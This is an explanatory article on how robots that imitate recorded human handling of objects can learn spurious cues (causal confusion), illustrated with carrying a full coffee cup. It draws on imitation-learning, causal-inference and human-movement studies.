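# Causal confusion when robots imitate careful human handling of objects

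## Careful handling and how robots learn it from people

Many robots learn to handle objects by imitating recordings of people. When something could spill or break, people slow down, change their grip or clear a space first. A robot can learn these visible signs of care without learning what prompted them. Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion, where the robot relies on something that accompanied the person's action instead of on its cause.

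A person carries a full cup of coffee across a room to a table she has cleared. She walks slowly and keeps the cup upright in both hands. A robot must learn to carry cups from a video of this. The video shows the cleared table and how she carries the cup, but it doesn't show that the coffee would have ended up on the floor if she had been less careful.

### Three possible errors with a full cup

The robot can misidentify the reason for care. In this example, the person moves slowly because the cup is full. But if she clears the table every time she carries a full cup, a bare table predicts slow movement in the recordings as reliably as a full cup does. A robot that learns to use the bare table as its cue will carry an empty cup slowly across a bare table, which is harmless, but it will also carry a full cup quickly across a cluttered table and could spill it.

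The robot can also misidentify which part of the movement prevents spills. Coffee stays in a cup that accelerates gently and tilts little. When the cup travels in a straight line at constant speed, the surface stays as flat as it does at rest. Walking slowly helps because the person's speed changes little when she starts and stops. A robot that has learned only to move slowly may still start and stop abruptly enough to spill the coffee. Her two-handed grip is harder to interpret, because it may have steadied the cup or she may have been warming her fingers.

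A robot may also misidentify the harm that careful handling is meant to prevent. Suppose it learns that people carry a full cup carefully only to keep the cup from breaking. It will carry a full porcelain cup properly, so the first tests will look fine, but it will move too fast with a full steel mug, which cannot break, and spill the contents. A lid also helps distinguish the two harms. A full cup with a tight lid can hardly spill, so a robot that had understood that the danger was spilling could speed up.

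The reason for care consists of the fact that called for care and the harm to be prevented. A correlate of care is any feature that accompanies careful handling in the data, whether or not it matters, such as the bare table or the slow walk.

### From a recording to a policy

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, as video alone or with the actions also logged. A policy is the learned rule a robot uses to choose its actions from what it observes. The most direct way to learn a policy from demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation.

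Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets this out as an ordinary prediction problem. Cut the demonstrations into M pairs, each with a state sⱼ and the action aⱼ that the demonstrator took in it. Write f(s, θ) for the action that the policy outputs in state s when its adjustable parameters have the values θ. For actions that vary continuously, such as the speed of a hand, training looks for the θ that minimizes the average squared error:

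(1/M) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ)‖²

The score only compares actions with actions, so a policy that slows down for bare tables scores the same as one that slows down for full cups, as long as bare tables and full cups always occur together in the data. Santana notes that the method needs no explicit access to the demonstrator's internal decision-making. This is convenient for the engineer but a problem for anyone who wants the robot to learn the reason for care.

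The score also covers only situations that the demonstrator encountered. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. It can result from an outside change, such as a move to a new kitchen, or from the robot's own actions. For example, the demonstrator never let the coffee slosh, so the recordings contain no sloshing coffee. If the robot tilts the cup slightly too far, it is immediately in a state that nobody has shown it how to recover from.

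Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, restate the standard worst-case result. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps, the total error can grow as T²ε, because one early error can spoil every later step. If the demonstrator labels the states the robot actually reaches, the growth drops to the order of Tε. With 100 steps and an error probability of 0.001, ignoring constants, this reduces the total from 10 bad steps to 0.1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to observations absent from the training data, and warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success on the task.

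Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and the robot then looks for motions that score well under it. A reward function scores states or motions according to what the person wants. In the cup example, it might give a large penalty for spilled coffee and a small one for every second that passes. A penalty on spills would lead the robot to start slowly with a full cup and quickly with an empty one, and to do something sensible with a bowl of soup, even if nobody had demonstrated carrying one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts cloning, which replicates the expert's behavior, with inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer the objective behind it and so predict what the expert would do in new circumstances. It is less certain whether the method would find a penalty on spills or merely one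 on speed, since several rules, and several reward functions, can fit the same recordings equally well.

Much recent work uses vision-language-action models, large policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot motion. Developers build them on networks already trained on images and text from the web. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that most recent ones have three to seven billion parameters and that most observe only the present moment. Processing a long history takes a lot of computing and gives the policy more chances to pick up a cue that merely accompanies the right action. But a policy without that history can miss information it needs. If a cup is opaque and the camera sees it from the side, the only visible evidence that it is full may be that someone poured coffee into it ten seconds earlier.

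### Human video and teleoperated robots

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot itself, with a joystick for instance, and the computer logs each command alongside the camera images. The logged commands are exact action labels that need no conversion for that robot. A video of a person carrying a cup has no such labels, so developers have to estimate the position of the hand in each frame and convert its path into one for the robot's gripper. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how hidden fingers, ambiguous depth and camera-tracking errors distort the path, which can lead to wrong action labels.

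Two of the gaps they describe directly affect careful handling. First, images cannot fully determine forces and contact, so it remains uncertain from the video how firmly the person squeezed the cup. Second, human hands differ from robot grippers. A robot with one arm cannot copy a two-handed grip, so a person or an algorithm has to decide which parts of that grip to keep. This means deciding which part of the movement protects the object, and an engineer may do so without noticing.

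Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, compared human first-person video with teleoperated recordings and found that the robot arms moved more slowly and less smoothly than the human hands and idled more, with long pauses. Slowness in teleoperated data is therefore poor evidence of care, because the arm is also slow with objects that don't need careful handling, such as a sponge. A change of pace in human video is probably more informative, but the video doesn't record forces.

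Human video is a concern now because robot developers are acquiring a great deal of it. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports for CNN that one Californian company, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, who wear cameras on their heads while they cook and clean. Ma and colleagues estimate that all publicly available teleoperated robot data total roughly 20,000 hours. Cost explains the gap, since filming people requires a recording device and an hourly wage of $5 to $20, while teleoperation requires a robot, a trained operator and a staged scene.

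Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video, the cheaper data, and an otherwise identical model on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both further on the same robot tasks. The model that started from human video predicted the recorded robot actions with about 20% less error on tasks absent from that further training, and the two models had similar error on tasks included in it. This is good evidence that human video is useful for training robots, but it isn't evidence either way about care, because average error over recorded actions can miss the same failures as the cloning score above.

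### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the error with a car. Two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioral cloning. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard; network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well on the recordings. On the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

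Training does little to prevent this because the wrong rule fits nearly all the data. Suppose a typical stop lasts three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. The light is on in 29 of the 30 frames, so the rule "brake if the light is on" fails only on the first, when a pedestrian has stepped into the road and the car needs to start braking. When A drives by itself, the light stays dark until A brakes, so A never starts braking. De Haan and colleagues treat it as the telltale symptom that A drives worse than B despite having more information. They call this causal misidentification and define it as the failure of cloned policies that misidentify the causes of the expert's actions.

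*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same example and describes the hazard on the road as a confounder, a factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together. The hazard makes the driver brake, and it also lights the indicator. Similarly, the cup's fullness makes the person both slow down and clear the table.

The cup mistake is harder to notice than the brake-light mistake, however, because how the robot carries the cup doesn't affect whether the table is bare. A car that brakes once by accident sets off its own brake light, which makes the policy keep braking, so the error soon becomes obvious. The robot's mistake can stay hidden for months, until the first evening when nobody clears the table. A closer counterpart to the brake light would be the robot's own recent speed, if the policy can observe it, since the policy could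 learn to move slowly just because it was moving slowly a moment ago.

Spencer and colleagues dispute that the car example is about causes. They argue that every relevant variable is observed in the set-ups of de Haan and colleagues, so there is no true confounder. In their view, plain behavioral cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every situation and a policy flexible enough to represent the expert. They attribute the failure to limited data or an overly restricted policy, made worse by feedback between the car's actions and its inputs. They grant that an unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

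For careful handling, the concession seems more important than the objection. A camera cannot see coffee in an opaque cup, so the coffee is an unobserved cause. A glass cup would fix that, but careful people still do not rush full cups across cluttered tables, so the recordings would not cover every situation either.

### Clumsiness and unfamiliar hazards

A robot can break a cup for reasons unrelated to causal confusion. It may respond to the right fact and attempt the right motion but still drop the cup. Santana lists several causes of such failures, including a network with too little capacity, noisy sensors, and delayed or inaccurate motor commands.

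Plain lack of skill is still common. *EgoContact* (Deryło, Gavryushin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine current methods could predict where a person's finger would touch an object. With one guess each, all nine did worse than a baseline that pointed at the center of the object, although the baseline had the advantage of being given the object's location.

A robot may also fail because a hazard is new to it. If the recordings contain no stemmed glasses, a robot that snaps a stem has not misread the recordings, because they had no examples for it to learn from. More varied recordings would help with that problem, but they reduce causal confusion only if they break up the misleading pairing, for instance by including full cups on cluttered tables. Adding ten thousand more recordings of full cups on bare tables would not reduce the confusion.

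An experimenter can tell these failures apart by keeping the hazard fixed and changing the suspected cue. For example, the robot can carry a full cup across a bare table, then across a table with a few things at the far end, well out of its way. A clumsy robot spills in both cases, and a robot that has never encountered a full cup has no particular reason to do better on the bare table. If the robot carries the cup well across the bare table but rushes it across the other, it has the skill and has seen the hazard, so the cue is probably the cause. Real failures will often have more than one cause.

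*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes such a case, in which a real robot had to pull a target book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared with the horizontal pull. In tests against that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. The researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations with this pairing and rebalanced the training data. Success rose to 84%, so the background cue had caused most of the failures.

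## What recordings can and cannot settle about the reasons for care

The developers of the book-pulling robot traced its errors to the white background only after watching it fail. Until then, they had only the recordings. How much recordings alone can reveal about a person's reasons is partly a mathematical question, and we can answer most of it with an example that involves counting a few cups.

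### A hundred recordings of cups

Suppose a developer has 100 recordings. In 50 of them a person carries a full cup slowly over a bare table, and in the other 50 a person carries an empty cup fast over a cluttered one. The rules "slow if the cup is full" and "slow if the table is bare" both predict the speed in all 100. They predict different speeds for a full cup over a cluttered table and an empty cup over a bare one, but no recording shows either. Training will therefore produce whichever rule the network learns more easily, which may well be the one about the table, since the tabletop fills far more of the image than the coffee in the cup.

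We now add ten recordings of full cups among clutter, nine of them slow and one fast. The table shows how many recordings each rule predicts correctly. It also includes two rules that combine the cues.

| Rule | First 100 | All 110 | Full cup, clutter | Empty cup, bare table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow if full | 100 | 109 (99.1%) | slow | fast |
| Slow if bare | 100 | 101 (91.8%) | fast | slow |
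| Slow if full or bare | 100 | 109 (99.1%) | slow | slow |
| Slow if full and bare | 100 | 101 (91.8%) | fast | fast |

The gap of seven percentage points understates the evidence against the bare-table rule. Suppose people break whichever rule they follow one time in ten, independently each time. The original 100 recordings are then equally probable under both rules, but the ten new ones are 9⁸ times, or about 43 million times, more probable under "slow if full" than under "slow if bare".

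The recordings leave some questions open. "Slow if full or bare" also scores 109, and only a recording of an empty cup on a bare table could distinguish it from "slow if full", though confusing the two would delay the robot by a few seconds at most. The person in the one fast recording may not have minded a spill or may have been distracted. If every full cup held hot coffee, people may have slowed down because of the heat. A robot that learned "slow if hot" would then rush a full glass of cold milk.

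A training procedure can also fail to use good evidence. If the same ten recordings are mixed into 10,000 of the original kind, the bare-table rule is right in 10,001 cases out of 10,010. The odds against the rule are still 43 million to one, but a network trained to minimize average error would improve its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point by dropping the rule.

### Why irrelevant features predict the next action

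De Haan and colleagues give a reason to expect such pairings in almost any demonstration, however careful the developer is. They describe imitation with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The graph represents what the demonstrator sees at time t as features X₁ᵗ, X₂ᵗ and so on, which here might include how full the cup is and whether the table is bare. Some of these features have arrows to the demonstrator's action Aᵗ, and the rest, called nuisance variables, do not. The previous observation and action, written together as Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], have arrows to every current feature, including the nuisance variables.

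Suppose a person is slowly carrying a full cup on a saucer with a teaspoon. Because she walks slowly, the cup stays full and the spoon stays quiet. The full cup makes her take another slow step, so a quiet spoon predicts a slow step, although she would walk just as slowly without the spoon. Much of what a camera records depends on the recent past in this way, and any of it can become a correlate of care.

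The usual statistical test for causes failed to identify them when de Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple simulated task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the expert's action once the past is known. Two features were causes of the action and one was a nuisance variable. Without accounting for the past, the causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.65. With the past known, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance variable. At face value, these results mean that none of the three is a cause.

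The test failed because the car's current state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so it adds no information to them. The test would fail for cups for the same reason. A cup holds the same amount of coffee now as it did a moment ago, so the test would rule out fullness as a cause of careful handling.

### Setting a feature instead of observing it

In the notation of causal inference, p(A | X) is the probability of an action among the recordings in which the observation happened to be X, and p(A | do(X)) is its probability if someone sets the observation to X. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. A neighbor who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes can infer something about the season, and so about rain, but a farmer who switches it on for ten minutes as an experiment learns nothing about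 the season from that. In a causal graph, setting a variable removes every arrow that leads into it.

In the first 100 recordings, p(slow | bare) is 100%. If an assistant then clears or clutters the table at random while half the cups are still full, a person who only cares about the coffee will walk slowly on half of the trips over a bare table, so p(slow | do(bare)) is 50%.

Behavioral cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of an action given the observed features. De Haan and colleagues argue that a robot needs p(A | do(X)), because distribution shift acts like someone setting the features by hand. The shift produces combinations of features that the demonstrator's habits never would, which changes how nuisance variables correlate with the right action but not how the true causes affect it.

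They then prove that a learner with the wrong graph cannot get p(A | do(X)) right everywhere. Once all arrows into the features are gone, a feature can be related to the action only through an arrow from the feature to the action. If the learner's p(A | do(X)) equals the demonstrator's, the same features must be unrelated to the action in both graphs, so the graphs must have the same arrows.

The assumptions that De Haan and colleagues call mild seem demanding for a kitchen. The learner has to agree with the demonstrator on every combination of features, including scenes that nobody would arrange. The models must also be faithful, which means that no two influences cancel so exactly that the statistics show no sign of them. The proof also assumes separate, meaningful features, but a camera supplies pixels.

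*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must learn an approximate causal model of its environment to perform well under a large enough set of distribution shifts. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's choices become optimal. The paper also proves the converse, that an agent with an accurate enough causal model can perform well under those shifts.

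The theorem doesn't show that a robot has to understand spills before anyone can trust it with coffee. It covers decisions that leave the relevant part of the environment unchanged, such as labeling an image, but a robot's speed changes what the coffee does. The set of shifts is also very large, since it includes every mixture of a broad class of interventions on the environment's variables. A robot that works in one household might meet only a dozen kinds of change and handle them all with a rule that is causally wrong.

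According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent can generalize to new tasks without knowing the causal relation between variables observed at the same moment, but it needs that knowledge to generalize to new domains. A robot could therefore learn to stack cups and lay tables in its training kitchen without learning how full cups and bare tables are causally related, so its success at new tasks there is weak evidence of how it will do in a different kitchen.

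### Two missing counterfactuals

A recording of a person handling a cup of coffee shows one scene, one motion and one result. It doesn't show what the person would have done in a different scene, or what would have happened to the coffee if they had moved differently. People easily confuse these two counterfactuals because viewers fill in both without effort.

A developer can investigate how the person's decisions depend on her surroundings by putting clutter on the table and asking her to carry the cup again. De Haan and colleagues use a version of this in which an expert says what she would do in states the robot has reached. Enough answers identify what made the person careful. They don't establish that anything would have gone wrong if she had been less careful, since people are also careful out of habit, and some will carry a cup slowly even when its lid is screwed on.

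A developer can find out what would have happened to the coffee by carrying the same cup faster, somewhere a spill would do no damage. This test shows which harms the slow walk prevented, but not which of them the person who carried it had in mind. A fast walk might spill the coffee and also rattle the spoon loudly enough to wake a baby. To find out which one she was worried about, the developer has to go back to her and see whether she still walks slowly when the cup has a lid or the baby is out.

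*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) explains why recordings alone cannot fill these gaps. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. How often people walk slowly past bare tables is a question about seeing. Whether a person would slow down if someone cleared the table is a question about doing. Whether this coffee would have spilled on this trip if the person carrying it had hurried is a question about imagining, because the trip is over and she did not hurry.

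Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost any system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions.

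One way to build the other system is to let a single hidden variable, such as a secret coin toss every morning, determine everything. Heads produces a full cup, a bare table and a slow walk, while tails produces an empty cup, a cluttered table and a fast walk. This model reproduces the 100 recordings perfectly, yet in it neither filling a cup by hand nor clearing a table by hand would change anyone's speed. We reject the model as absurd because of what we already know about people and coffee, not because of anything in the recordings.

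The difference between observing an action and imposing it can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. The technical-report version of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* describes an invented disease to which some patients have a natural resistance. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors give a drug mostly to patients with that symptom. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. These numbers were chosen to make the point, and real cases will usually be milder. Still, careful handling has much the same structure, because people choose their tables, grips and speeds based on what they know about the cup.

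### Hazards that people remove before the recording starts

People often take their most important precaution before they pick anything up. Suppose a woman carries a cup over a table 200 times, with 50 trips for each combination of full or empty cup and cluttered or bare table. Whenever the cup is full and the table is cluttered, she clears the table before switching on the camera. The recordings then show 100 full cups carried slowly over bare tables and 100 empty cups carried fast, half over bare tables and half over clutter. They never show the most dangerous combination, a full cup over clutter, because she took the precaution of clearing the table before filming.

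These data are better than the original 100 recordings in one respect. The 50 empty cups on bare tables count against "slow if bare", which now fits only 150 of the 200 recordings. But "slow if full and bare" fits all 200, just as "slow if full" does, and a robot following "slow if full and bare" would carry a full cup through clutter at top speed. Her tidying removed the only scene that could have exposed this rule, a full cup in clutter.

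Even "slow if full" describes only part of her precaution. When the cup was full and the table was cluttered, she also cleared the table, which no rule about walking speed includes. A robot that learned only this rule would carry the cup slowly between the laptops without moving them first.

If the developer also discards recordings in which something went wrong, the spills disappear too, and the data contain neither the hazard nor the harm. Richens and Everitt's theorem is little help here because they list selection bias among the changes that interventions do not naturally describe. Some methods infer prohibitions from what people never do, but recordings do not show whether people avoided a situation or it never came up.

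Starting the camera earlier would help, because the recording would then include the tidying, perhaps a minute before the cup moves. But a policy that observes only the present moment, as most recent vision-language-action models do, would still have trouble connecting the tidying to the cup's movement.

### What the person knows and the camera misses

In the examples so far, the camera could see the coffee. An opaque cup hides the coffee from the camera, but the person knows it is there because they poured it or can feel its weight. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the ordinary situation for imitation, with unobserved confounders generally present whenever the expert saw something that the imitator cannot.

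*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows how missing information can hurt an imitator, using the example of drones that film traffic from above. Drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a small mathematical version, the drivers always respond correctly and earn a reward of 1. An imitator that matches the frequencies of their actions exactly, given everything the drone sees, earns 0.5.

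The same arithmetic applies to cups. If half the cups are full and all look alike, a policy that copies the frequencies will walk slowly on a random half of its trips, so it will hurry with a full cup on a quarter of all trips. If the person walks at 0.4 meters per second with full cups and 1.2 with empty ones, a policy trained to minimize squared error would have the smallest error at 0.8, a speed that nobody demonstrated. More recordings would only bring that policy closer to 0.8.

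Zhang and colleagues work out when imitation is still possible. If the imitator observes everything the demonstrator acts on, and no hidden factor influences the action, plain cloning reproduces the demonstrator's results. Their general condition is weaker. It requires only that, once the arrows leading out of the action are deleted from the causal graph, some set of observable features blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. If the graph is all that anyone knows, this condition is necessary and sufficient.

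A hidden fact is therefore harmless if it affects only the person's action. Suppose she also walks slowly on days when her knee hurts. Her knee has no other effect on the coffee, so a robot that ignores it and copies her mixture of speeds will get the same results on average. The contents of the cup affect both her speed and the chance of a spill, so an opaque cup can cause errors unless the robot can see something else that reveals the contents, such as footage of the coffee being poured.

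Extra information can also make an imitator fail when it would have succeeded without it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the highway example in which the hidden tail light had no direct effect on the outcome. A policy that used only the front car's velocity matched the distribution of the drivers' rewards almost exactly, at a distance of 0.002, but the distance was 0.29 for a policy that also used the braking of a car on the left. Both the hidden light and the weather affected that car's braking, and the weather also affected the reward, so using the braking created a misleading link between the action and the reward.

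Where the condition fails, the robot can sometimes still match the person's results by using the actual frequencies in the data. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, an observed variable that carries all of the action's effect on the outcome. For the cup, this might be whether coffee lands in the saucer. If that is all that matters, the robot needs a policy that keeps the saucer dry as often as the person does. Carrying every cup slowly would do that, though it would take longer. The recordings contain no empty cup carried slowly, but we don't need a recording to know that it wouldn't spill.

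All of these results concern matching the demonstrator's performance. A robot that carries every cup slowly spills as little as she does without having identified her reason for being careful.

Carrying a cup also takes many actions in a row. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the condition to sequences of actions in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022). Tagor, Li and Bareinboim then made it practical for tasks of a thousand steps or more in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026). In their tests, simulated robots walked through mazes while a hidden wind disturbed both the robot and its compass. Robots trained with methods that used every input learned to turn with the compass, and almost never reached the goal when the wind changed. Robots trained with two new methods that excluded the misleading inputs averaged about 90% of the expert's success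 rate.

Excluding the compass was not enough by itself. Plain cloning with the right inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, but only 31% in one that took a humanoid robot more than 1,000 steps, because small errors accumulated. The bigger obstacle for a kitchen is that someone would have to draw a causal graph of cups, tables and people, whereas the researchers already knew the graph for their maze. Kaddour and colleagues warn that the available data are often not enough to test the assumptions in such a graph.

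Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, rely on assumptions about noise instead. They separate facts that the expert knows and the imitator doesn't, such as the contents of the cup, from noise that neither of them observes, such as a jolt from an uneven floor. The recorded action is

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

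where π is the expert's policy, sₜ the visible state, uₜ the fact only the expert knows, and εₜ the noise. A policy cloned from the full history hₜ will learn some of the noise as though the expert had intended it, because the noise also shaped the recent states. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise simply adds to the action and that its influence is gone after k steps. History from before then is unrelated to the current noise but still helps to predict the current state. Averaging over everything that shares the same older history makes the noise cancel, which leaves a condition that the learned policy π̂ has to satisfy:

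E[aₜ − π̂(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The effect of the hidden fact does not cancel out, and the policy can use only what the history reveals about that fact. The bound on how far the imitator falls short of the expert over T steps includes a separate term, 2T²δ, where δ measures how much of the hidden fact the history leaves undetermined. More recordings reduce the other term, which contains the learning error, but they do not reduce δ. If nothing in the history distinguishes a full cup from an empty one, δ stays large.

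In simulations with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the method came closest to the expert, while ordinary cloning did little better than random actions in a ticket-pricing task and learned nothing useful in three locomotion tasks. The method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, up to 20 steps. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k generally cannot be verified from data. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) presents a related method for hidden factors that affect any number of consecutive actions, which might suit demonstrations where a person's tired arm shakes the whole time they carry an object across a room.

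Histories also include recent speed, which, like a brake light, is a result of the demonstrator's decision and not a reason for it. A person's slow first steps are a sign that the cup is full, but the robot learns nothing about the cup from its own first steps. The useful parts of a history are the ones the robot did not produce, such as the pouring.

### When the matter can be settled

The impossibility results apply to someone who has recordings and no other knowledge. Developers are rarely that badly off.

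Developers can vary the scenes they record. Before each recording, they can toss a separate coin for each feature, such as whether the container is full, whether it has a lid, and whether there is clutter around it. This keeps any two of those features from consistently occurring together, which is also why researchers randomize drug trials. In 100 recordings, each of the four combinations of any two features will come up about 25 times. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is over a million for 20 features, but developers don't need a recording for each set.

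If a developer arranges scenes at random, recordings of them can establish which visible facts a person responds to, provided that the person leaves the clutter where it is. The recordings can't establish whether the person responds to facts that the developer never thought to vary, and some scenes are too dangerous to stage at random. The developer can replace hot coffee with water in a plastic cup, but people may be less careful with it.

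Physics can often supply the missing fact about the coffee. Bareinboim and colleagues make an exception for cases where the mechanisms are known, as in Newtonian physics, because one can then calculate the answer to any causal question. In a cup of radius r that accelerates steadily at a, the surface of the coffee tilts with a slope of a/g, where g is 9.8 meters per second squared, so the coffee climbs the rear wall by ra/g. With a radius of 4 centimeters and coffee 1 centimeter below the rim, it spills at about 2.5 meters per second squared whatever the table is like, though sloshing can make it spill sooner.

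Such a calculation requires the fill level, which the camera may not show. It also doesn't establish whether a spill would matter to anyone, since coffee spills as easily over a stone counter as over a passport.

The simplest way to find out what someone is being careful about is to ask. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stood beside the cup. Robots trained with existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and they failed once it was gone. In *CIVIL*, teachers placed markers on the objects that mattered and said aloud what they were doing. Robots trained this way succeeded more often, especially in situations absent from the demonstrations. But a marker on the cup only shows which object matters, and a teacher who says "pick up the cup" does not mention any harm to avoid. Saying "Slowly, it's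 full to the brim" would come closer to giving the reason for care.

Web text contains many sentences like that one, so a network pretrained on it may start with some knowledge of spills. Experiments are needed to determine whether that knowledge affects how the robot moves.

A robot can also learn from recordings how to find things out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained purely by imitation learned to experiment on variables they had never encountered, and to use causal links absent from their training data, as long as they could intervene during the test. A robot with a force sensor in its wrist could lift an opaque cup slightly before carrying it. A quarter of a liter of coffee weighs about 250 grams, so the sensor would show whether the cup held coffee before any could spill. People may well do the same when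 they pick up a cup, in a movement so small that a video barely shows it.

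## Measurements of careful people: speed, grip and touch

Carrying an object is easier to see on video than the test lift before it. Researchers in Italy, Portugal and Switzerland have recorded dozens of people moving full and empty cups, and have trained programs to judge from the movement alone whether a person was being careful. The researchers counted every movement of a full cup as careful and every movement of an empty one as not careful, and by that measure the programs are often right. But a full cup is also heavier than an empty one, some people are slow with every cup, and others hurry with full ones. A few of the experiments separate these possibilities.

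### Two models of a moving wrist

In *From human action understanding to robot action execution* (Duarte, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2020), six men picked up a cup and handed it to someone across a table. The cups were of three kinds, including a champagne cup, and each was either empty or 90% full of water. A motion-capture system tracked the giver's wrist. The men moved full cups more slowly than empty ones, and the difference was clearest at the start of the movement.

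Using recordings of three of the men, the researchers built one model of how a wrist moves with a full cup and another of how it moves with an empty one. Each model gives a speed fᵢ(x) for a wrist at distance x from the point where the cup changes hands. A classifier compares the actual speed ẋ of a new movement with both predictions. It assigns a belief bᵢ to each model, and the two beliefs always add up to 1. At every time step it computes

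gᵢ = ε [ e·fᵢ(x) + (bᵢ − 0.5)·fᵢ(x)² ], where e = ẋ − b₁f₁(x) − b₂f₂(x)

Here e is the gap between the actual speed and a blend of the two predictions, and ε sets how quickly the beliefs change. Belief shifts toward the model with the larger g and away from the other.

Suppose the full-cup model predicts 0.3 meters per second at some distance, the empty-cup model predicts 0.6, and both beliefs start at 0.5. The blended prediction is 0.45. If the wrist moves at 0.35, e = −0.1, so g is −0.03ε for the full-cup model and −0.06ε for the empty-cup model, and belief shifts toward "careful". If the wrist moves at 0.5, belief shifts the other way. At the start, the classifier does little more than check which of two typical speeds the wrist is closer to. The classifier usually settled within 20 to 40 time steps.

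Four new people then each placed a new cup on a shelf, ten times full and ten times empty, for 40 trials of each kind. The classifier labelled 93% of the full-cup trials as careful, missing about three. It also labelled 20% of the empty-cup trials, or eight, as careful.

A robot arm adjusted how it handled the cup based on the classification. When the classification was "careful", the arm kept its gripper's orientation fixed so that the cup stayed upright. Otherwise, it moved in whatever way suited its joints, which was faster but would spill any water. The eight false alarms would therefore slow the robot a little, while the three misses would cause spills.

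The two models contain only distance and speed, so the robot did not learn from the men that keeping a cup upright keeps the water in. Duarte and colleagues leave the cup's orientation to future work. The robot inferred from people's movements when to be careful, but engineers had already decided what careful handling would involve.

### Weight, water and the cup itself

The full cups were heavier, so weight alone might have slowed the six men down. Weight affects how people move and release their grip during handovers. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2025) analyzed these effects in *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers* and used the results to design a robot's grip release.

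In *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) used coins and screws to vary the weight of a glass independently of whether it held water. They prepared four identical transparent glasses, two full to the brim with water and two with no water. In each pair, one glass weighed 167 grams and the other 667. Fifteen people moved the glasses between a scale and two sets of shelves while a motion-capture system tracked their hands and the humanoid robot iCub recorded them with one of its cameras. For each person in turn, the researchers trained a neural network on the other people's movements and tested it on that person's.

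Using the robot's camera, the network distinguished glasses filled to the brim from glasses without water with about 91% accuracy. It distinguished heavy glasses from light ones with only 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Motion capture raised the accuracy for weight to 62%, and comparing only glasses with the same contents did not improve it.

If weight were the main reason people slowed down, the effect of an extra half kilogram should have been easy to detect. At least in this task, people seem to have adjusted mostly to the water. Lastrico and colleagues don't rule out an effect of weight, since they tested only some features of the movement and earlier research suggests that vertical speed is the best indicator of weight. Still, their design varied weight separately from fullness, whereas the two were linked in the six men's handovers.

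The dataset doesn't separate the word "careful" from fullness. *The Effects of Selected Object Features on a Pick-and-Place Task* (Lastrico, Belcamino and colleagues, 2024), which describes the dataset, defines carefulness as adjusting arm motion to minimize spilling. It notes that other objects call for other kinds of care. A person carries a full glass slowly and keeps it level, but would keep a ceramic vase well away from nearby objects. A classifier that has only hand speed would miss the care of someone who steers a vase around a lamp at normal speed.

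The definition therefore fixes in advance which harm the person wants to prevent. That is fine for detecting full glasses, but a developer who wants to find out which harm people have in mind also needs to vary the possible harms, for example by using unbreakable mugs and tight lids.

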